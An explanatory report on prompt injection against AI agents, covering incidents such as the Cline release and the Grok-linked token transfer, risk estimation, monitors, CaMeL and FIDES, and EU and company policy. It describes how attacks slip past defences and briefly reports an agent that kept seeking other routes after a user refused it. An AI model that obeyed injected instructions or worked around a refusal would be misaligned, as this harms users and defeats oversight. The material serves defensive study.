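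On 17 February someone published an altered version of Cline's command-line program, using the credential that Cline had missed. It stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, and describes the effect on users as low. The attacker could have installed something much more harmful.

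The second attack took cryptocurrency. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reports that on 4 May a user of the social network X asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, an automated trading program. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, and Bankrbot carried it out. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr, the company behind the program, said the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account, not to staff at Bankr or xAI.

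Even here the loss is uncertain. The AI Incident Database lists the tokens' value as about $200,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000 in its summary and $155,000 to $180,000 in its explanation. The recipient soon sold the tokens, and the AI Incident Database reports only that linked funds were "later returned or converted", so the final loss may be well below the value of the transfer.

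### Signs of more attempts

Researchers can look for attacks without waiting for one to succeed. Google searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion public web pages for text aimed at AI systems. It looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles that discuss prompt injection. The rest were mainly pranks, messages telling AI systems to stay away, and attempts to get them to recommend a business. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and showed little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

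The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. Google does not give the number of pages behind the percentage, so the rise could come from a handful of extra pages. The search also left out most social media, private email and any attack with unusual wording. It could not show whether an AI system had processed any of these pages or followed the instructions in them.

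Later reports suggest that attackers' interest has continued to grow. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Ordinary companies use the technique too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as a measure against abuse, had sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, and that it promised in December to stop.

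### How high success rates and few incidents can both be true

An attack enters the public record only if someone attempts it, it succeeds, the victim notices and somebody reports it. As a formula:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone detects and reports

Very different situations can therefore produce the same record. In this invented example, each of three situations leads to ten recorded incidents a year.

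| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Detected and reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Attacks in use are weaker than those in tests | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Most successes stay hidden | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

The number of incidents is not enough to determine whether there are few attackers or whether most successful attacks stay hidden. The two situations call for different responses, because the danger could rise quickly if there are few attackers now and more take an interest, whereas if most successes are hidden, the damage is already 100 times larger than recorded.

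Limited access is another possible reason for the low count. An attacker who fools an assistant that has no private data and no way to send anything out may gain nothing. Many tests would count such an attack as a success, but no victim would have a loss to report. This protection weakens as companies connect their assistants to email, files and payment systems.

Researchers could test each explanation. To find out whether attackers are rare, they could run decoy agents with realistic mailboxes and count the malicious messages that arrive. Companies could also publish how many messages their filters scan and how many attacks they catch, although these counts would miss the attacks that got through.

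Successful attacks that go unnoticed are harder to count. To detect some of them, a company could plant a false password in a mailbox that an agent can read. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use that password, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of a leak. The company could also pick past sessions at random and have investigators check whether the agent's actions followed from the user's request or from something it had read. Such a review works only if the company keeps full records of what the agent read and did.

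Researchers could estimate how many incidents go unreported with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one confidential list contains 40 incidents, another contains 30, and 6 appear on both. The second list then contains 15% of the incidents on the first. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.15 = 200, although the two lists together contain only 64. The estimate is valid only if the lists are independent. Public databases usually aren't, because they draw on the same news coverage. The Grok-linked theft, for example, appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Well-publicised cases that appear on every list make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

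Researchers could collect attacks that criminals have used and run them against a copy of the deployed system, with its normal settings and permissions. If these attacks rarely succeed while a red team's attacks often do, the red team's tests are harsher than current criminal use. That result could quickly go out of date, because criminals can copy the red team's methods once they become public.

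### From attempts to expected loss

The simplest estimate of risk multiplies three numbers:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × probability of success × average loss per success

If a company's agent faces 10,000 attempted attacks a year and each success costs the company $50,000, it should expect to lose $0.5 million a year at a 0.1% success rate and $50 million at a 10% rate. A test using a fixed list of attacks could produce the lower rate, and an adaptive test of the same agent could produce the higher one. Nasr and colleagues found even wider gaps between the two kinds of test.

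The right rate depends on who is attacking. If 95% of the attempts are copies of old attacks and 5% come from skilled attackers who adapt, the company should expect 9.5 successes from the first group and 50 from the second. The expected loss is then about $3 million, and the skilled attackers account for 84% of it. Estimating how many attackers are skilled may therefore improve the forecast more than another round of testing.

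The success rate and the number of attempts must also be in the same units. If the adaptive test's 10% is an ASR@100, it applies to a whole campaign of 100 attempts. The company's 10,000 attempts would then be 100 campaigns, with 10 expected successes and an expected loss of $0.5 million. Applying the 10% to each message would overstate the loss by a factor of 100.

The three numbers also affect one another. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits, so a method that works well should attract more attempts. A company that estimates next year's loss from this year's number of attempts may therefore underestimate it, even if it assumes a high success rate. A good defence can reduce the loss both by stopping attacks and by driving attackers to other targets.

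The average loss is often the hardest number to estimate, as the Cline attack illustrates. The 4,000 downloads apparently did little damage because the attacker installed a legitimate program. With the same weakness and the same access, a program that caused an average of $1,000 of damage per download would have caused $4 million in total. Severity ratings for software flaws do not estimate financial loss, and they can differ for the same flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the June flaw critical, while Microsoft gave it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10.

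### Risk models, expert estimates and insurance

More elaborate risk models break these quantities into smaller parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. The models divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They cover attacks made with AI rather than attacks on it, but the same structure would suit prompt injection.

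Such a model makes its assumptions visible, but its estimate cannot be more certain than its inputs. If the number of attempts, the success rate and the average loss are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 (10^√3) in either direction. A central estimate of $5 million would then have a range of about $90,000 to $270 million.

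Where there are no incident data, researchers ask experts to estimate the risk. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on both AI models and the sale of synthetic DNA. These figures are informed judgements that cannot be checked against a series of past events.

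Insurers have a financial reason to estimate the risks of AI accurately, and some have moved to exclude them from cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI failures.

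To cover the company in the example, an insurer would have to charge at least $0.5 million a year if it believed the lower success rate and at least $50 million if it believed the higher one. Even an insurer that knew the expected loss exactly could face many claims at once, because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $50,000 each year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely pay much more than $0.5 million. If one attack works on all of them or none, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other.

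## Limits enforced outside the model

The strongest argument that guarantees are still available is that an insurer would not need to know how often attackers fool an agent if a fooled agent could do no harm. Under this approach, the developer accepts that the model may produce any output, and puts an ordinary program between that output and anything it could affect. Programmers write that program's rules, so they can guarantee its worst-case behaviour.

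### Checking actions instead of judging text

Amer and colleagues prove one theorem about guards, which are programs that judge a text before anyone uses it, and another about execution monitors. An execution monitor is a program outside the model that checks each action before it takes effect and can stop it. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. Any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, because later good behaviour does not undo a leak. A monitor is exact if it always stops the action that would make a sequence forbidden and never interferes with a permitted sequence.

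Under the theorem, an exact monitor exists if and only if some program can decide, for every finite sequence of actions, whether the policy forbids it. If such a program exists, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, an exact monitor lets through all the permitted sequences and only those, so feeding it a sequence one action at a time shows whether the policy forbids that sequence. If the policy is undecidable, a monitor that stops every forbidden sequence must also stop infinitely many permitted ones.

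A policy that only lists forbidden actions always meets this condition. Take the earlier example of a program that silently runs a second program and deletes the user's files if the second one finishes. No guard can tell from the text of every such program whether it will delete anything. A monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it can let the program run and stop it if it tries to delete a file.

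The result assumes that the monitor can see and stop every action. It also depends on what counts as an action. If the forbidden action is giving someone a text, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, and if the policy on texts is undecidable, neither a monitor nor a guard can correctly judge every text.

A monitor that can only stop an agent's actions cannot make the agent complete a required task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, which a monitor cannot ensure by stopping the agent.

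### Giving the agent less to misuse

The oldest way to limit damage is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, and without that permission a hidden instruction can't make it send any.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build agents along similar lines. Their general rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service agent of this kind might only be able to link to a customer's last order or to the password page.

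A second design uses isolated copies of the model. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly sent to accounts, but it cannot affect any other file.

In a third design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

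### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with checks on the data. It uses two language models, following a design by Willison. A privileged model plans the work without receiving any untrusted material, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

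1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the messages, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the text "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the messages to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model never sees what the variable contains.
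3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The extracted address carries a label showing that it came from untrusted messages.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function written in advance. The function receives the name of the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or denies the action.

Suppose an attacker posts a message giving a false address for Bob. The attacker cannot add a step to the program, which already exists, but the quarantined model may return the false address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources will then block the outgoing message. It will also block the message when an untrusted source gives the correct address, because the label records only where the address came from. In that case, the policy prevents a task that an undefended agent would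 have completed.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues used. According to CaMeL's published results, as quoted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), none of 963 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 963 succeeded with o4-mini-high.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the CaMeL defence on an extended version of AgentDojo, in which agents delegate work to other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The tests used no policies on the data, so the fixed plans alone produced the improvement.

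Limits enforced outside the model can stop an agent from completing many harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it works, completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports a similar gap between CaMeL and its own system. CaMeL let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 40.4% of harmless tasks, while Kairos let through 1.3% and completed 84.6%. Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, who had little reason to tune CaMeL well.

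Much of the loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. The loss also depends on the model. In the published results, CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini-high, so some of the loss should shrink as models get better at writing plans.

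### Microsoft's use of labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that relies on labels but doesn't make the model write the whole plan first. Each piece of data has one label that records whether it is trusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

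FIDES uses an ordinary program to check two rules before an agent acts. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. To keep these rules from constantly blocking the agent, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. To determine whether an email requests a meeting, the planning model can query an isolated model that may answer only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

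A standard attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with them on. The zero is partly due to the test's design, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a company deploying an agent would have no list of the fields attackers will use. Still, the result depends much less on the attacker's skill than a filter's score does, because a message's wording doesn't affect its label.

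The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel figure for FIDES to 68%, but better models cannot recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A company can therefore expect to lose more tasks with an agent that acts on the contents of its mail than with one that files it.

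### Leaks around the labels

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them. In an example by Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then send an email that depends on the variable. FIDES deliberately does not control indirect leaks of this kind, because preventing them would block too many useful actions.

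An outside attacker doesn't write the plan, so such a leak is possible only if the plan already branches in the wrong place. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model's answer determines the agent's next step. A hidden instruction makes that answer match a private note, so anyone who can see which step the agent takes learns the note's contents.

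Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which labels follow such indirect routes, and wrote computer-checked proofs of its security. The proofs cover every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, but they do not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. In tests, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, so a proof about information flow evidently does not rule out everything a benchmark counts as a successful attack.

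CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications over Slack. The first agent asked the second for the applications, which came from a database containing a hidden instruction. The first agent then included the summary in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted, followed the hidden instruction in it, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

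This attack worked even though the average success rate in the tests was only 0.2%. The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. Agents completed fewer tasks with the remedy, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent starts. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without approval, and return it to the model for repair. It can also require that a plan eventually closes a ticket, which a monitor cannot do. The check includes runs that the plan could never produce, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

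### An email assistant with one rule

Suppose the company with the email assistant still checks outgoing addresses against a list, but now holds messages to unlisted addresses for the user's approval instead of blocking them. A monitor on the mail server enforces this rule, and the assistant cannot change the list.

If a hidden instruction in a message makes the assistant try to forward tax documents to a stranger, the monitor detects that the address is not on the list and shows the user the address and the attachments. It does this whether the model follows one such instruction in a million or every one. If the assistant can send data out only through the mail server and the monitor works correctly, no document reaches an unlisted address without the user's approval.

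The rule has no effect on many other things that could go wrong.

| What the attacker wants | Does the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Send documents to a new address without approval | Yes |
| Send documents through a web link or an image that loads from the attacker's site | No, unless the monitor also controls web requests |
| Get the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment | No, because the colleague is on the list |
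| Hide private data in a reply, using characters that do not show on the screen | No, if the recipient is on the list or the user approves the reply |
| Delete a warning or move it to a folder the user never opens | No, because nothing leaves the mailbox |
| Make the summary false or leave out an urgent message | No |

A fixed plan would close some of these gaps. If the user asked for a summary, the plan would include only reading and summarising, and a hidden instruction could not add a step that sends or deletes anything. The summary could still be false. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the model to write an empty summary. Only a stricter rule that bars untrusted content from the result would prevent this, but an assistant under that rule could not summarise mail from strangers.

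### Rules that people have to write

The monitor enforces the rule as written, including any mistakes in it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that looked for an action's destination in fields with names such as "recipient" and "email". AgentDojo's tool for sending mail calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check did not cover them. In the banking tests, which did not involve that tool, the check reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, and all the remaining successes were password changes. Once engineers find an error like this, they can correct it permanently, which is an advantage over retraining a model, but an attacker may find it first.

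Broad permissions are harder to secure, but people want agents that can handle tasks nobody listed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Even a short list of permissions can allow too much. An agent allowed only to find and move files could still find confidential ones and move them to a public drive.

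### When approval becomes a habit

An agent with narrow permissions can ask the user to approve actions that no rule anticipated, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests. Most of those are probably harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

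If the email assistant's user were no more careful than the testers, an attacker who fooled the model 20 times would get about 17 approvals. The guarantee would still hold, since nothing would have gone to a new address without approval. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Users might also read requests to write to a new address more carefully, because these would be rarer than requests to run a command.

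The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script, for instance, approves whatever the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent kept trying other ways to do the same thing.

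Users can write rules in advance to reduce approval requests, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission may not suit a later situation. Anthropic now has a classifier review most actions instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and in a separate test with purpose-built attacks it missed 7%. It did much better than the testers, but a classifier is a guardrail, so its protection is again a measured rate and not a guarantee. The strongest arrangement is probably to forbid a few actions outright and reserve human approval for rare actions that can't be undone.

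### Harm done by words alone

None of these designs stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. The chatbot's only action is to send text, so a monitor would have to judge that text and would face the same difficulties as guards. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Amer and colleagues point out that if the harm lies in what the reader does next, a monitor that can see and stop that action can still prevent the harm. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA could check orders, if it can recognise the dangerous ones. For fraud, harassment or false medical advice, there is often no later point at which anyone could step in.

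### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend guarantees from single actions to an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to supply three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot replace such a guarantee, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

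For the email assistant, the world model could be little more than a description of the mail server, and the specification could be a list of addresses. A specification that no human should come to harm would need a world model that predicts how people respond to the system's actions. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that it will provide strong guarantees against major threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both, but the page also includes a pointed question about how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology. The critics' case is strong wherever people are part of the system but much weaker for software, because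 its designers set the rules of the world they need to model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, the main public programme in this field, to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools that help AI write software with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. Such tools could also verify execution monitors, whose guarantees hold only if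 their code is correct.

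## How policy is written without behavioural guarantees

Controls outside a model can rule out certain actions, but some harms can result from text alone, and nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will never explain how to make a weapon. A law or company policy on such harms has to specify how much failure is acceptable, against which attackers, and how to tell whether a system has exceeded that limit.

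### What a calibrated policy needs

In a calibrated policy, the requirements match the estimated probability and severity of harm. For example, a rule might allow the email assistant to leak a private document from at most 1% of test mailboxes when an attacker knows how the assistant works and can send its user 100 messages. This rule defines a failure and limits its probability for a stated attacker. Lawmakers would also need to know how much damage a leaked document does before choosing the 1% limit, and enforcing it would require a test that someone other than the company could run.

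Such policy is harder to write for a general-purpose model. A leaked document is easy to recognise, but nobody has settled which texts count as "instructions for making a weapon". Tests estimate the probability of a successful attack only for the attackers who took part, and public incident records are too sparse to show how much damage one typically does. An update can also change the model's behaviour the day after the model passes its tests.

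Lawmakers who don't set an acceptable failure rate may end up requiring zero failures. China's draft rules for generative AI required a guarantee that both training data and outputs were truthful. A developer could have complied only by blocking nearly all outputs or leaving the market. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven et al., 2024) reports that the final version, from July 2023, dropped the requirement and covered only services open to the public.

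Lawmakers can also set too weak a requirement by choosing the wrong test. If a law had required the fixed attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiments to succeed less than 1% of the time, GPT-5 Mini would have complied without any defence, even though adaptive attacks succeeded against it in three-quarters of scenarios.

More often, lawmakers require "appropriate" protection without specifying how much. The standard can then rise as methods improve, without a new law. But a company can't tell in advance whether it complies, and a regulator may struggle to show that it doesn't.

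The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment written for governments and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Rescorla similarly warns that policymakers struggle to tell which measures will work and which will do nothing or make matters worse.

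### Advice that assumes attacks will succeed

Security agencies have avoided some of this difficulty by advising organisations to plan for a successful attack. In the NCSC's December 2025 warning, David C describes prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after an organisation has applied its defences. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

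He suggests judging the risk by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The system's owner then doesn't need to estimate how often attacks succeed. An assistant that can only sort newsletters would pass this check, because an attacker could do little with it, but one that can release payments on its own would fail, however well its model had done in tests.

David C also recommends a rule for permissions, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool that the company wouldn't let the stranger use. He also advises organisations to log failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. He suggests being wary of any product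 whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

The weak point is that the organisation using the system decides what harm is tolerable, even when other people suffer it. In David C's example of a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, the employer loses little if one unsuitable person gets an interview. The honest applicant who misses out may lose much more, but has no say in whether the employer uses the system.

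NIST's advice of June 2026 emphasises maintenance more. It recommends constant red-teaming to find new attacks before criminals do, continuous updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit damage and recover quickly "when, not if, an exploit occurs". NIST says the aim is to make attacks too expensive, but it gives no target for their cost. To check whether a company had met this aim, a regulator would need to know how much a new attack costs to find and how much attackers can afford.

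Continuous updating suits a service the developer runs on its own computers. It does much less for an open model, because the developer can't correct copies people have already downloaded. For a hosted service, the NIST and NCSC advice works well together, because the updates NIST recommends make attacks less likely to succeed and the limits the NCSC recommends reduce the harm from those that do. But both are only advice, and a company can ignore them.

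### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It permits "high-risk" uses, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs, under set conditions. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

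The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the main robustness duties for high-risk systems. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs. Protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, address inputs designed to make a model fail.

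*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between failures caused by inputs that have drifted away from a system's training data and failures caused by someone altering the inputs on purpose. Article 15 of the Act deals with ordinary errors and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, but sets no maximum failure rate for either. It is also unclear whether a customer who jailbreaks a system counts as an unauthorised third party, since the customer has permission to use it.

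The recruiter's CV software would be a high-risk system. Suppose a hidden instruction gets a candidate an interview in 2% of attempts. Article 15 does not settle whether 98% resistance is appropriate. A provider might argue that it is, because the harm is modest and no method offers certainty. A rejected applicant might answer that a simpler program would have ignored the instruction every time.

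*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists several checks that have no yes-or-no answer. One is whether robustness testing is thorough and covers all relevant scenarios. Nobody can fully establish this when attackers can reword a prompt without limit. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The legal article *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, but courts and regulators don't have to adopt them.

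Technical standards should eventually make the duty more precise, because a system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, which covers how providers manage quality within their organisations, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

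Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as CV software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The postponement doesn't define an appropriate level of robustness, but it will help if it leads to usable standards.

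### The code for the most advanced models

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, and carry out and document "adversarial testing". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The text of these duties, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, does not specify how capable the testers must be or what result is good enough.

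The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide in advance what they will accept, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This is close to a calibrated policy, but the estimate doesn't have to be a number, and the Code gives "moderate" as one example of an adequate answer.

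Developers also choose their own limits. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that setting limits in advance at least stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a launch. It found that almost no one in the industry had defined acceptable risk at the time, and warned that commercial interests could make developers less cautious. Public scrutiny is also limited because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in some circumstances.

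The Code normally requires developers to define risk levels by what the model can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that the levels could instead reflect expected harm, with specific protections for each. The difference matters because two models may be equally capable in biology while one takes ten minutes to jailbreak and the other seven hours. The Code partly allows for this by letting developers add risk estimates to their definitions and by requiring a safety margin that accounts for safeguards failing.

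The Code is much more specific about attackers who want to steal a model than about those who want to misuse it. Developers must protect an unreleased model against outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, testers must match the abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to a scenario that the developer writes. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking.

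Today's safeguards against misuse would probably all fail if they had to withstand the same attackers as the defences against theft. Ten such attackers working full-time for three months would put in roughly 5,000 hours. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several developers had adopted thresholds before any law required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who proposed the idea in 2023 explains that a company was originally meant to declare in advance that a model with certain capabilities was unsafe to train without certain protections, which would give it a strong reason to develop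 those protections in time.

In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

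That criticism applies to only half of the commitment. OpenAI can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and outsiders can at least argue about the result. They can't check whether OpenAI has reduced the risk sufficiently without knowing how much reduction it considers sufficient. The threshold may still change what the company does. OpenAI reports that when its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

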